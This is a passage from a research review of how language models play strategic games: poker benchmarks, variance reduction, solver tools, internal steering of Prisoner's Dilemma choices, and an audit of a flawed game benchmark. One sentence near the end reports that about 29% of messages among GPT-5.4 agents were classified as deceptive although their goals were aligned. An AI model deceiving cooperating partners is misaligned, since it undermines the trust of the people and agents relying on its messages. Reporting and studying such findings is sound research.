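Scores above 1 are due to chance, and the margins of error are wide (GPT-5.4's disclosed score could be as low as 0.82). Still, four of the five models came close to a best response when they could read the strategy. Llama did not benefit from the same information. Most of the models in Zhang and Sarkar's study, covered in the previous section, also responded well to opponents described in the prompt.

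The hidden matches don't test learning fairly, because a model met its opponent for one deal and saw at most a few moves, too few for even a perfect player to work out the opponent's program. In the tournament, reasoning about the opponent also wasn't correlated with higher winnings, even in games where the opponent's strategy mattered most. Reasoning about the model's own cards was correlated with higher winnings in games that depended on those cards, as was planning in games with high temporal contingency. These correlations don't show that the reasoning raised winnings, since a model may simply write more about its cards when they decide the hand.

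A larger thinking budget raised average winnings in all four model families tested. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro's gain was statistically clear, and it came from just three games.

### Does the ranking carry over?

To test whether the tournament had measured skill at only one type of game, the researchers tried the models on others. Before play began, they predicted each model's strength in ten new betting games. The predicted and actual rankings nearly matched, with a rank correlation of 0.96 (1 would be identical). In ten card games without betting, the correlation with the original ranking was 0.83.

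The researchers also built six games outside the betting-game generator: three card games, a board game with hidden pieces, a repeated market and a contract negotiation. Scores on the betting games had correlations of 0.66 to 0.88 with results on the individual games, and 0.95 with the average across all six. LMArena, a general ranking of chatbots, predicted the same results less well, with a correlation of 0.72. The betting games still predicted the results after the researchers controlled for LMArena, but the size of that advantage is uncertain because the comparison included only ten models.

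Even when the correlation is high, a model's rank can differ greatly between games. Claude Fable 5.1 came first in the board game and third in the market, but between sixth and eighth in the card games. The researchers also scored these six games by having the models play one another. The results therefore show that the ranking carries over between games, but not that a model near equilibrium in one game will be near equilibrium in another.

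The market and negotiation games are not zero-sum, but they were scored by the difference between the two players' payoffs, so lowering the other player's payoff by a point counted as much as earning one. Models that ranked higher in the betting games tended to take a larger share of each negotiated deal (a correlation of 0.82). Ranking higher was less strongly correlated with the total value the two players created (0.54).

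### Faults in the rulebooks

Errors in program-generated rulebooks can make a model lose points even when it reasons correctly from the text. An audit found problems in 34 of the 50 rulebooks. Most left out a detail that was specified only in the software, such as whether an auction prize let the winner swap a random card. Twelve misstated when a hidden cost was deducted. Later checks also found a software bug that affected about 1% of matches.

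Both players read the same rulebook and each model played both seats, so its faults did not directly favour either side. The researchers corrected the rulebooks and replayed 542 matches from the affected games. The models made the same decisions 84 to 94% of the time, only slightly less often than they repeat their own answers to an identical prompt. One of seven model pairings, GPT-5.4 against GPT-6 Astra, changed significantly, though the companies may have updated those models in the meantime. When the researchers fully reran the four games most likely to matter, no model moved more than one place.

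One check used in this work would suit other benchmarks. A different model rebuilt each game from its rulebook alone, and the rebuilt version was compared with the original software. When rule changes were planted in ten games to test the method, it caught 66 of the 68 that affected play and did not flag harmless rewording.

### Full-scale poker

In two-player Texas hold'em, each player has two private cards and shares five more, which arrive over four betting rounds. "No-limit" means a player can bet any amount up to everything they have. For the GTO Wizard Benchmark, published in March 2026, Provost and colleagues had 14 language models play 5,000 hands each. Each player started every hand with 200 big blinds. The models saw the cards and betting history as text and had no calculator.

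All four researchers work for the poker-training company that makes GTO Wizard AI, the near-equilibrium opponent, so the company is measuring other firms' models against its own product. The program is strong. It beat Slumbot, the winner of the last annual computer poker competition, by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands over 150,000 hands, while a strong professional typically wins about 5. But a win over one opponent does not measure exploitability. Provost and colleagues put their program's exploitability close to zero, and outsiders can play against it but can't inspect its strategy.

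#### Taking out the luck

Even 5,000 hands are too few if a couple of lucky cards can decide a huge pot. The benchmark corrects for this with a method called AIVAT. Suppose a model's position is worth 40 chips on average over all the cards that might come next, and the card that arrives raises this to 100. AIVAT treats the extra 60 chips as luck and subtracts them from the result. After a bad card, it adds chips instead. These corrections average zero, so rough estimates of a position's value remove less of the noise but don't favour either player.

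*Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026) describes a second part of the method, in which AIVAT averages the result over the other hands that the opponent might have held. This is possible because a model can't see its opponent's cards, so it would have acted the same way if they had been different. Together, the two parts cut the standard deviation to about a third. The number of hands needed is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, which explains the tenfold reduction mentioned earlier.

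The test is still expensive. GPT-5.4's 5,000 hands cost $1,915 and took 636 hours of running time. Stopping early would save money, but testers may be tempted to stop when the score looks good. *AV-AIVAT* (2026) proposes a stopping rule that remains valid however often they check the score.

#### Results

| Player | Big blinds per 100 hands |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, highest reasoning setting | −16.0 |
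| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning setting | −17.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −39.2 |
| Grok 4 | −60.0 |
| Always folds | −64.6 |
| GPT-4o | −64.9 |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 |
| Always checks or calls | −241.1 |
| Chooses at random | −284.9 |
| Always bets everything | −380.6 |

A player who always folds loses only the forced bets, which are half a big blind in one seat and a whole one in the other, or an average of 75 big blinds per 100 hands. The measured loss is a little lower, presumably because the opponent sometimes folds first. GPT-4 lost 136 big blinds per 100 hands, about twice as much as it would have lost by always folding. GPT-4o and Grok 4 did about as well as the folding player. In less than three years, the loss for OpenAI's models fell from GPT-4's 136 to 16 for GPT-5.3. The differences among the top few models are within the margin of error.

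Some losses came from misreading the cards. GPT-5.3 got its own hand wrong about 2% of the time, usually by confusing cards of the same suit with cards of different suits. In an example Li and colleagues quote from the benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 had a four, with two more fours on the table, but reasoned as if it had a king and a queen and no pair.

Later results are better, but the models still lost. Li and colleagues tested two newer models against the same opponent in April and May 2026. GPT-5.5 lost 13.2 big blinds per 100 hands and Claude Opus 4.7 lost 17.0. According to GTO Wizard's undated *AI Poker Leaderboard*, none of the major language models has won. The two scores predate GPT-6 Astra, so they are weak evidence of what the best models could do by the end of 2026.

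Vals AI's *Poker Agent* instead ranks 17 models by having them play one another over 20,000 hands at ten-seat tables. Models can adapt to what they have seen of the others' behaviour, which the GENSTRAT and GTO Wizard tests do not allow, but a model's winnings then depend on how weak its opponents are.

### Why models break even in one test and lose in the other

The newest models account for only part of the difference. GPT-5.4 ranked near the top of the GENSTRAT tournament but lost 17.8 big blinds per 100 hands at full poker.

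The main reason is probably the size of the game. Models in GENSTRAT made only two or three decisions per deal on average, and the solved games are the ones whose remaining possibilities fit on one computer. A model can often work through such a game from its rules. Full poker has far too many possible situations, so a model has to rely on general principles and rough estimates, such as guessing the opponent's hand from their bets.

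Players can also lose more from a mistake in the GTO Wizard Benchmark. Each player starts with 200 big blinds, more than 130 times the starting pot of 1.5, so a small misjudgement early in a hand can lead to a much larger bet later. In the GENSTRAT game with the devalued kings, each player has only 7 chips left to bet, and the pot starts at 6.

An informal experiment supports this explanation, but only weakly, because the post describing it gives no figures. In *Game-theoretic reasoning scales in general and with test-time compute*, weyxie tested three Claude models on simplified versions of poker's last betting round. With reasoning switched on, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 got close to equilibrium, while Haiku 4.5 did poorly. The post attributes the models' poor results in full poker to a lack of expertise and confusing training data, and predicts that larger models will overcome both.

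#### Neither result rules out exploitation

weyxie also argues that doing fairly well against a program near equilibrium reveals little about a model's strategy. The three-card example shows why. If Column calls two thirds of the time, Row averages a third of a chip per deal with or without bluffing. A Row player who never bluffs therefore matches the equilibrium result, but would drop to zero against a Column player who noticed and folded to every bet.

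Provost and colleagues saw a similar habit in GPT-5.3. When the opponent opened the betting, GPT-5.3 reraised only with its best hands and called with most of the others. A clever opponent could therefore infer from a reraise that GPT-5.3 was strong, and fold. GTO Wizard AI does not adjust to its opponents, so it never exploited this habit. A best-responding opponent could win at least the 16 big blinds that GPT-5.3 lost, because it could always play as GTO Wizard AI did, but how much more it could win is unknown. In GENSTRAT, breaking even likewise gives only a lower bound on exploitability, in this case near zero, and the check on mixing adds only a partial estimate.

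### What tools and written guidance change

Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, examined the mistakes older models made at poker, then gave a small model access to a solver. Some mistakes were factual. GPT-4o judged a king and a ten to be a weak hand, although it had about a 60% chance of winning. In other cases, a model's action contradicted its reasoning, as when Qwen2.5-3B concluded that it should fold a ten and a three, then raised.

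The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B to query a solver for the equilibrium action and the odds of winning. The model's opponents included CFR+, a program that approaches equilibrium by repeatedly playing against itself and reducing its regret, the gap between what it won and what a better action would have won. In Leduc hold'em, a poker game played with a six-card deck, the untrained model lost 68.5 chips to CFR+ over 100 games. Training it to imitate expert play and rewarding low-regret actions, without a solver, cut the loss to 34 chips. With the solver, it lost 3. In limit Texas hold'em, where the rules fix the bet sizes, using the solver cut the model's loss to a similar program from 101 chips to 5.

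The improvement over the untrained model is large, but 100 games are too few to separate models with similar results. Without any tool, GPT-4o and o4-mini each lost only 8 chips to CFR+ in Leduc hold'em, where a single game can be worth up to 14 chips. The small model learned to consult a solver and follow its recommendations, which could be enough in practice, but the experiment provides no evidence that the model could work out the same moves itself.

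PokerSkill uses ordinary software to read the cards and the betting, then select advice that human experts wrote for that type of situation. It uses no solver during play. The library covers about 60 betting sequences and 23 classes of hand, and its advice on opening hands draws on the experts' knowledge of equilibrium play. The software also limits the model to actions that the rules classify as reasonable. Li and colleagues tested the system against GTO Wizard AI over at least 5,000 hands per model. The table gives the results in big blinds per 100 hands.

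| Player | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −13.2 | −5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 | −8.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −17.0 | −8.7 |
| Rules with no language model | not applicable | −13.2 |

The guidance cut losses by about half or more, though the gain for Opus 4.7 is only slightly larger than its standard error. GPT-5.5 alone and the rules alone each lost 13.2, and the combination lost less than half as much, so the model seems to contribute something the rules lack. It is hard to tell how much, because the version without a model always took the first action on the software's list, and a better way of choosing from that list might have narrowed the gap.

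The comparison also mixes two kinds of help, a description of the cards and expert advice. The software identifies the hand and describes the shared cards, which prevents many of the misreadings that hurt the unaided models. Some of the improvement may therefore come from reading the cards correctly rather than from better strategy. Li and colleagues could separate the two effects by giving a model the software's description without the expert advice.

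The guidance may even make a model easier to exploit. Li and colleagues have published the code, and the system is deterministic apart from the language model's choices, so an opponent could study which actions it allows with each type of hand. A match against GTO Wizard AI would not reveal any such weakness, because that program does not adapt to its opponents.

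## How wording and internal computation affect equilibrium play

Renaming the actions in a payoff table does not change its equilibria, so a player who reasons only from the payoffs should choose the same way under any names. Language models often choose differently when the names change. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos measured how much the names affect models' choices in the Prisoner's Dilemma, then examined the models' internal computation for a cause.

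### Cooperation without reasoning

Four open-weight models played copies of themselves for 50 rounds. The prompt instructed each model to maximise its own total payoff and stated that the equilibrium was for both players to defect. When asked for a one-word answer, Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B cooperated in every round of every run, while the much smaller Llama-3-8B cooperated 2% of the time.

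Reasoning step by step moved the three larger models towards defection. Their Nash distance, which is 2 if both players always cooperate and 0 if both always defect, fell from 2.00 to an average of 0.00 for Llama-3-70B, 0.29 for Qwen2.5-72B and 0.44 for Qwen2.5-32B. Qwen2.5-32B varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.75, so at least one of its ten runs must have been mostly cooperative. When told that the opponent would not see their reasoning, the three models averaged between 0.84 and 1.34.

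A May 2026 version of *What Suppresses Nash Equilibrium Play in Large Language Models?* reported that step-by-step reasoning moved Llama-3-8B's play further from equilibrium. That result disappeared when the researchers ran each condition 10 or 15 times.

*Corrupted by reasoning* describes a similar contrast in public goods games, the shared-pot type that Teo used. Llama-3.3-70B contributed about 90%, while OpenAI's o1 and o3 reasoning models averaged about 40%. Because these are different models, reasoning may not be the only cause of the difference.

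### Reading the choice layer by layer

A language model converts a prompt into long lists of numbers and revises them in a series of layers (32 in Llama-3-8B). After the last layer, an output step turns the numbers into probabilities for the next word. The logit lens applies this output step after each earlier layer to estimate which word would be most probable if the model stopped there. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos compared only "Cooperate" and "Defect", rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1.

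In roughly the first three quarters of Llama-3-8B's layers, the readings leaned towards defection. The probability of cooperation then surged to 95% at layer 30, before a final correction cut it to 39%. The researchers call the surge an override. Llama-3-70B had a similar late surge, to 97%, but its last reading was still 82%. In Qwen2.5-72B, the probability of cooperation fell as low as 13% in the middle layers, then jumped to 97% and ended at 59%.

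Llama-3-70B had the highest final reading for cooperation, yet its Nash distance with step-by-step reasoning was 0.00, meaning it always defected. This contradicts the researchers' argument that the size of the final correction tracks how each model behaves when it reasons step by step. The paper mistakenly describes the 0.00 distance as full cooperation.

Differences between the prompts may explain part of the mismatch. In the behavioural tests, the models received prompts in their usual chat format and built up a real history of play. For the internal readings, the researchers used plain text and invented histories. They also took the readings at a point where Llama-3-8B, when left to continue, wrote "Please respond with your answer" instead of naming an action, so the lens was comparing two words that the model was unlikely to write next.

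#### Do the models work out the equilibrium?

In the May version, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos concluded that models compute the equilibrium and then suppress it. An early lean towards the word "Defect" is weak evidence for that. Simple classifiers they trained on Llama-3-8B's internal states recovered the opponent's past play with 96% accuracy at the first layer, but never identified the equilibrium action more than 56% of the time.

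Sobotka and colleagues found better evidence in a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B. A simple readout of the model's internal states estimated the mixed equilibria of randomly generated zero-sum games well above chance. The same kind of readout did no better than chance when given only the raw payoffs, so the model must have done some of the relevant computation itself.

The May version also suggested that training on human feedback had probably produced the cooperative surge. The researchers later tested the base version of Llama-3-8B, which has had no such training. Its reading for cooperation rose to about 99% and did not fall afterward. The model thus already favoured the cooperative word before it was trained to follow instructions, and the later training reduced that preference.

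### Altering one internal direction

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos changed these internal states to test whether they affect the choice. They identified a direction in Llama-3-8B's internal states (a fixed pattern of changes to the numbers) that they associated with cooperation. Shifting the states one way along this direction at three layers raised the probability of defection from 61% to 99.5%. Shifting them the opposite way raised cooperation to 97%, but the model's text had started to break down.

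A gentler method kept the text fluent. The researchers set the internal state's component along the direction to a chosen value at a single layer and changed nothing else. As they moved through twenty values, the probability of cooperation rose steadily from 0% to 92.5%.

This shows that a small internal change can control the choice. It is weaker evidence that the researchers found where the model represents cooperation, because random directions also had large effects. Fixing the state along one random direction moved cooperation from 86% at one extreme to 4% at the other, and a second moved it from 79% to 11%. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos call the random effects erratic, partly because they had the opposite sign, but which end of a random direction counts as positive is arbitrary.

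The researchers also did not find the same direction when they repeated their procedure on three new sets of prompts. The three new directions were nearly identical to one another but unrelated to the original, and fixing the state along them never raised cooperation above 51%.

The original direction also does not represent cooperation in general. Steering that had made the model cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma made it choose the hare, the uncooperative option, in the Stag Hunt. In matching pennies, the same steering did not reliably control the model's choices.

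Other attempts at this kind of steering have had mixed success. When Sobotka and colleagues altered models' internal estimates of an opponent's strategy in payoff-table games, play moved towards the intended strategy in about 70% of trials, compared with the 50% expected by chance. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) steered a model with directions for traits such as altruism and forgiveness. This changed both its choices and its explanations, but sometimes in different ways, so the model may sound more generous without choosing more generously.

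### Neutral labels and random payoffs

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos next changed the prompt one feature at a time, again asking for a one-word answer. The table gives Player A's average cooperation rate.

| Prompt | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named Prisoner's Dilemma | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Equilibrium no longer stated | 3% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
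| Neutral description of the game | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Neutral description, payoffs rescaled | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Actions renamed Circle and Square as well | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

The three larger models kept cooperating when the actions were called "Cooperate" and "Defect". Without those words, they played an inconsistent mixture of the two actions, still far from the equilibrium of constant defection. The late internal surge in Llama-3-8B also disappeared when the words were removed.

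Llama-3-8B defected almost every time when the prompt named the game, but it cooperated in about half of the rounds when a neutral description presented the same payoffs and action names. Its near-perfect equilibrium play therefore came from recognising the game.

The researchers also generated 48 two-by-two games with random payoffs and neutral labels. Six had the structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma. In one of these, Player A gets 5 or 7 from Square and 4 or 6 from Circle, depending on Player B's choice. Square always gives A 1 more than Circle and is also better for B, but both players would get more if both chose Circle than if both chose Square. Llama-3-8B chose Circle 95% of the time and Qwen2.5-72B never did. Across the six games, the three models that had always cooperated in the named game cooperated between 0 and 39% of the time.

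None of the models showed a general ability to play equilibria. Qwen2.5-72B came within a Nash distance of 0.1 in 42% of the 48 games, Qwen2.5-32B in 17%, Llama-3-8B in 8% and Llama-3-70B in none. That threshold is too strict for the twelve games whose only equilibrium is mixed. Two players tossing fair coins for 50 rounds, as in the equilibrium of matching pennies, would meet it only about 39% of the time. In two of the twelve games, Qwen2.5-72B averaged 0.11 and 0.12, about what equilibrium play would produce by chance. Most of the other distances were much too large for chance to explain.

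#### Labels and newer models

The letter used to label an action can bias a model's choice. The models that Sobotka and colleagues studied often gave the best response a probability above 90% when it was labeled A, but a much lower probability when it was labeled B. Swapping the labels showed that the preference followed the letter, not the position in the list. GPT-5.4 mini favored B instead, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned before answering, mostly avoided the problem.

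*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) searched all 325 pairs of capital letters for action labels that would start a model's probability of cooperating near 25%, 50% or 75%. Anyone comparing models under one fixed pair of letters could therefore mistake a reaction to the letters for a strategic preference. The remedy is to repeat the test with the labels and their order swapped, but this is not yet standard practice. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) always listed A before B in its main experiment and acknowledges that the effect of this order is unresolved.

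Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tested models from 2024 and changed the internal states of only the smallest. Newer models can still cooperate without the word "cooperate" in the prompt. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models with randomised labels such as "Option J". Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The example prompt uses the textbook payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, so the models may have recognised the game from its numbers, but that alone would not explain why they behaved so differently.

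Some newer models also adjusted to the length of the game. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the ninth round of ten, then always defected in the last, when its opponent could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round.

### Stories around the same payoffs

Earlier research had found that the story surrounding a game strongly affected how models played. In *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure*, Lorè and Heydari (2024) tested the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt, Chicken and Prisoner's Delight, in which cooperating gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. They set each game in five situations, including a meeting of chief executives, an international summit and a conversation between friends, and ran each combination 300 times with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2.

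The researchers then estimated how much each game and each story helped to predict the choices. On average, the story mattered more for GPT-3.5 and the game mattered more for GPT-4. LLaMa-2 also responded more to the game, but by a smaller margin.

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a large exception to GPT-4's average. Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Same Game, Different Story*, read the individual cooperation rates off Lorè and Heydari's charts. GPT-4 never cooperated when the game was set in a business meeting, but did so about 99% of the time when it was set between friends. For LLaMa-2, the rate rose from 3% to 91%.

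Whether this is a strategic error is debatable. People care about their friends, so a story about friendship could reasonably change how much they value the outcomes, even if the points stay the same. But Lorè and Heydari had told the models to maximise their own gains, which weakens this defence. When asked to explain its choice, GPT-4 reasoned that it should cooperate because a single meeting offered no chance to repair the friendship, whereas game theorists usually treat a single meeting as a reason to defect.

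A model can also be consistent across stories without playing well. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 changed least between the business and friendship stories because it seldom cooperated in either. In the business version of Prisoner's Delight, where cooperating is the better action, it cooperated only 19% of the time.

Assigned roles can have a similar effect to stories. In *When Personas Override Payoffs* (2026), giving four agents role-based identities changed how often they reached equilibrium by up to 90 percentage points, even though they could see all the payoffs. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) tested prompts with a choice already filled in, and found that the wording of this default affected the models' choices more than which model was used.

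Some changes of wording don't affect the outcome. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) replaced "king" and "peasant" with neutral names in a game about sharing a common resource. GPT-4o-mini still exhausted the resource in all five runs, and GPT-4o preserved it in all five. Unlike a story about friends, the original names may have added little to what the rules already implied about who held power.

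### When different models meet

A model may treat another model differently from a copy of itself. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos therefore had their four models play one another in the named games, with each model in a pair playing both roles. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with one-word answers, any two of the larger models always cooperated.

Every pair that included Llama-3-8B ended up near mutual defection, with an average Nash distance of 0.07 to 0.09. At that distance, neither player could have cooperated in more than about three of the 50 rounds. Llama-3-8B defected and its partner soon did the same, which did not require the partner to reason far ahead.

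The researchers describe defection as contagious, but they tested only pairs and did not check whether a model that had played against Llama-3-8B would go on to defect against a different opponent. The effect may also depend on the prompt, since Llama-3-8B often cooperated when the description was neutral. Step-by-step reasoning weakened both the spread of defection and the steady cooperation between larger models, and the results varied widely from run to run.

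In matching pennies, a pair could again have a Nash distance near zero while one player scored much higher, as in the self-play matches described earlier in which Player A won every round. When different large models played each other, their average distance never exceeded 0.04, but Player A finished as much as 64 points ahead because the two switched between heads and tails almost in step. With step-by-step reasoning, Player B finished ahead instead in eleven of the twelve pairings.

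The seat may also have affected which equilibrium the models reached in Battle of the Sexes. Eleven of the twelve pairings met mostly or always at the opera, which Player A prefers, although Player B's prompt listed a higher payoff for the football match. The prompt also listed the opera first, so the models may have been favouring the first option rather than Player A's preferred one. Repeating the game with football listed first would separate the two explanations.

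## Errors found when a benchmark was audited

Faults in the software or the analysis can make benchmark results show strategic behaviour that never happened. In *Quantal Response Equilibrium as a Measure of Strategic Sophistication*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) had seven models play 1,855 games, mainly a bluffing game, a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a word-matching game and a clue-giving game. They concluded that the models moved towards equilibrium as they played, and ranked the models' strategic skill by λ, which measures how sharply a player responds to payoffs. They later audited their own data and withdrew or reversed many of these conclusions in a revision, *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*.

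| Claim in the first version | Fault | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 is the only model to play the Prisoner's Dilemma rationally | The software entered "defect" for empty answers | Withdrawn |
| The word game is trivially easy, because all models have equal ratings | The scoring made every game a draw | Ratings dropped; easiness confirmed by other evidence |
| Bluffing approaches its equilibrium rate of 0.340 | The equilibrium belonged to a different game | The rate is 2/3 |
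| Cooperation departs from equilibrium | Players did not know the latest possible final round | Cooperation no longer counts as a departure |
| Plain wording eliminates bluffing | Analysis bug | Result reversed |
| Models are near-equilibrium, quantal response or random players | Each model's fit used different data and options | Withdrawn |

### Empty answers recorded as moves

Some models write long reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning counts towards the reply's length limit. Kimi K2 and GPT-5-mini often reached the limit before naming a move. The software then received an empty answer and entered a fixed move instead, without marking it as a substitute.

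In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 78% of Kimi K2's answers were empty, and the software recorded each one as a defection. The first version reported that Kimi K2's cooperation fell from 77% to 5% over the game. It gave Kimi K2 a λ of 1.10, compared with about zero for every other model, and suggested that step-by-step reasoning might explain the difference. Kimi K2 also had the highest rating in this game, presumably because defecting against partners who usually cooperate earns a high score. The models that did answer cooperated 85 to 99.5% of the time.

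The bluffing game had the same fault. Substituted moves made up 99.5% of one model's recorded moves and 86% of the other's, which made both models appear to bluff very rarely.

A check in the first version failed to expose the problem. Pechon-Elkins and Chun had found a correlation of −0.95 between ratings in the clue-giving and bluffing games, which they interpreted as a trade-off between empathy and adversarial reasoning. They confirmed it by leaving out one model at a time. But the two faulty models had the two highest ratings in one game and the two lowest in the other, and at least one of them always remained in the data. Leaving out both still gives about −0.95, but this is weak support because only five models remain, and their ratings are partly based on games against the faulty two.

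In the word game, two players start with different words and try to name the same word at the same time. Model output was limited to 1,024 tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write), and more than 80% of the moves recorded for Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 were unusable. The software sometimes replaced an unusable move with the word "word", and it recorded 62 games as matches on that word. The scoring also gave both players the same score in every game, so all the ratings would have stayed equal however the models played. The task was easy, but the equal ratings were not evidence of that. In the 264 games without unusable moves, 99.6% of pairs found a match, 63% of them in the first round.

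#### Checking for missing answers

A validity mask, which records whether each move came from the model, would have caught the substituted moves and let researchers exclude them and report their number. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends checking how often replies reach the length limit before trusting any score. The acceptable share is a matter of judgement. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) recommends staying below 5%, after finding that 57% and 65% of replies were cut off on two question-answering tests. *Seeking in Space* (2026) leaves a result out of its ranking when more than 15% of replies are cut off.

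Excluding replies cut off by the length limit can also bias the results, since a model may run out of space mostly on the hardest decisions. Raising the limit and repeating the games is better.

Researchers can also run a dummy player that never gives a useful answer. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that a do-nothing program passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. A similar program passed none of the 397 tasks in *MultiVerse* (2026). In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a dummy that returned only empty answers would have appeared to defect every time.

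*MINDGAMES* (2026) audited another game benchmark, a competition with 944 submitted agents. In the final stage, half of the games of Secret Mafia, in which players try to identify hidden opponents, contained at least one error. The rankings therefore partly rewarded agents for surviving other players' mistakes. The Prisoner's Dilemma had no recorded errors, but the software replaced invalid moves with a default, so agents may still have made invalid moves.

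In *LLM CHESS* (2025), 54 of 76 models had games that ended abnormally. About 62% of the individual mistakes were replies that the software could not read as an action, and the rest were illegal moves. A loss in such a game may be weak evidence of how well the model plays chess. Shadarevian and colleagues reported the move substitutions in their card games. Seven of their twelve models needed none, and the highest rate among the others was 0.33% of moves.

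### The wrong target for bluffing

In the bluffing game, each player privately receives a number from 1 to 6, with equal probability, and claims to hold either that number or a higher one. Each player sets a threshold and challenges any claim that reaches it. An honest claim earns points equal to the number claimed. An unchallenged bluff earns more than an honest claim would have, but a player caught bluffing loses 4 points. The challenger gains 3 points for catching a bluff and loses 2 for challenging an honest claim.

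In the first version, Pechon-Elkins and Chun proposed that players holding 1, 2 or 3 should claim 6 with probabilities of 2/7, 1/3 and 2/5, respectively. The average of these, 0.340, became the target. The proposal also had the opponent challenge every claim of 5 or 6, so every bluff would be caught. They called it an approximation and noted in their appendix that a player holding 1 could gain about 6.4 points by claiming 4 instead, which is more than the 6 points that an honest claim can earn at most.

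In the corrected equilibrium, players with two of the three low numbers always bluff and players with the third never do. Challengers break even when there are two bluffs for every three honest claims, because catching two bluffs earns 6 points and challenging three honest claims loses 6. If bluffs were more common, it would always be better to challenge, and bluffers would do better to stop. If they were rarer, nobody would challenge and more players should bluff.

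Suppose that players holding 4, 5 or 6 are honest and that bluffers choose among those same three claims. Each number is equally likely, and two bluffs are needed for every three honest claims, so players holding 1, 2 or 3 must bluff 2/3 of the time. This calculation covers only the challenger's incentives. A full solution must also ensure that no player would gain by making a different claim, which depends on the exact payoffs in the software.

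Changing the target bluffing rate from 0.340 to 2/3 alters the meaning of the main result. Across all models, the recorded rate fell from 0.52 in the first two rounds to 0.35 in the last two. The first version treated this move toward 0.340 as learning and as evidence that the models updated their beliefs. But the gap from the new target roughly doubled, from 0.15 to 0.31. This doesn't show that the models got worse, because the average includes the two models whose moves came mostly from the software.

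Calculating each player's best response to the proposed strategies would have caught the error. The calculation has to use the rules in the software that runs the games, because a correct solution to the written rules can be wrong for the game actually played.

### An unknown final round

The Prisoner's Dilemma lasted a random number of rounds between 7 and 15. The first version assumed that both players knew the game could not go beyond round 15. Under that assumption, constant defection is the only equilibrium outcome, so the models' cooperation looked like a departure from equilibrium.

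But the prompts never told the models about the 15-round maximum. Without a known last round, cooperation can also be an equilibrium, so cooperating was not necessarily a mistake. However, the results don't show that the models cooperated for strategic reasons.

The description of the game's length in the prompt can affect how a model plays. Teo found that Qwen 2.5 models contributed more to a shared pot when the game had no fixed end than when it had a known number of rounds. To catch this kind of fault, researchers can list what each player is assumed to know in the equilibrium and compare the list with the prompt.

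### A reversed framing result

The first version reported that bluffing depended entirely on how the prompt described the game. With the usual wording about claims and challenges, Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed 59% of the time when it held a low number. With a formal description or a bare list of payoffs, Claude Haiku and GPT-4o-mini supposedly never bluffed. Pechon-Elkins and Chun concluded that the narrative wording had caused the strategic behaviour.

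An analysis bug had reversed the result. The false result was plausible because wording often does affect play, as the previous section described. But a bluffing rate of exactly zero in all four plain-language tests should have prompted someone to read the replies. Evidence from another setting also suggests that models can deceive without strategic language in the prompt. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues classified about 29% of messages among GPT-5.4 agents as deceptive, although the agents' goals were fully aligned and the prompts did not mention deception or strategy.

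Outsiders can use published transcripts to check whether a recorded move matches what the model wrote. Rerunning the games can test whether a finding holds up, but it can't recover the original replies. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) repeated games at temperature 0, the setting meant to minimise randomness, and still found an average of 5.5 different sequences of moves in every ten games.

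Researchers also have to act on the results of their checks. In a case from *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026), the scoring software gave full marks to an empty submission that its own validity check had rejected.

### Predicting choices that the fit has not seen

The first version also compared equilibrium play, quantal response and random choice as explanations of each model's bluffing, and sorted the seven models into three types by best fit. The revision withdrew this comparison because the number of possible actions and the completeness of the data differed between models.

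The replacement used one decision, whether a player holding 1, 2 or 3 bluffed. Pechon-Elkins and Chun fitted each explanation on 70% of the games and tested its predictions on the other 30%, repeating this with five different splits. The score is the average logarithm of the probability each explanation gave to the model's actual choice. Scores closer to zero are better, and predicting a 50% chance of a bluff every time scores −0.693.

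The table includes the five models with usable answers, although the researchers had to recover Gemini 2.5's moves from replies that were cut off. "Fitted rate" predicts that a model will bluff as often as it did in the first set of games, whatever number it holds.

| Model | Bluffing rate | Fitted rate | Constant rate of 2/3 | Old target | Quantal response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73% | −0.620 | −0.615 | −0.858 | −0.693 |
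| DeepSeek V3 | 63% | −0.650 | −0.644 | −0.857 | −0.691 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 11% | −0.363 | −1.020 | −0.472 | −0.693 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 29% | −0.605 | −0.899 | −0.619 | −0.693 |
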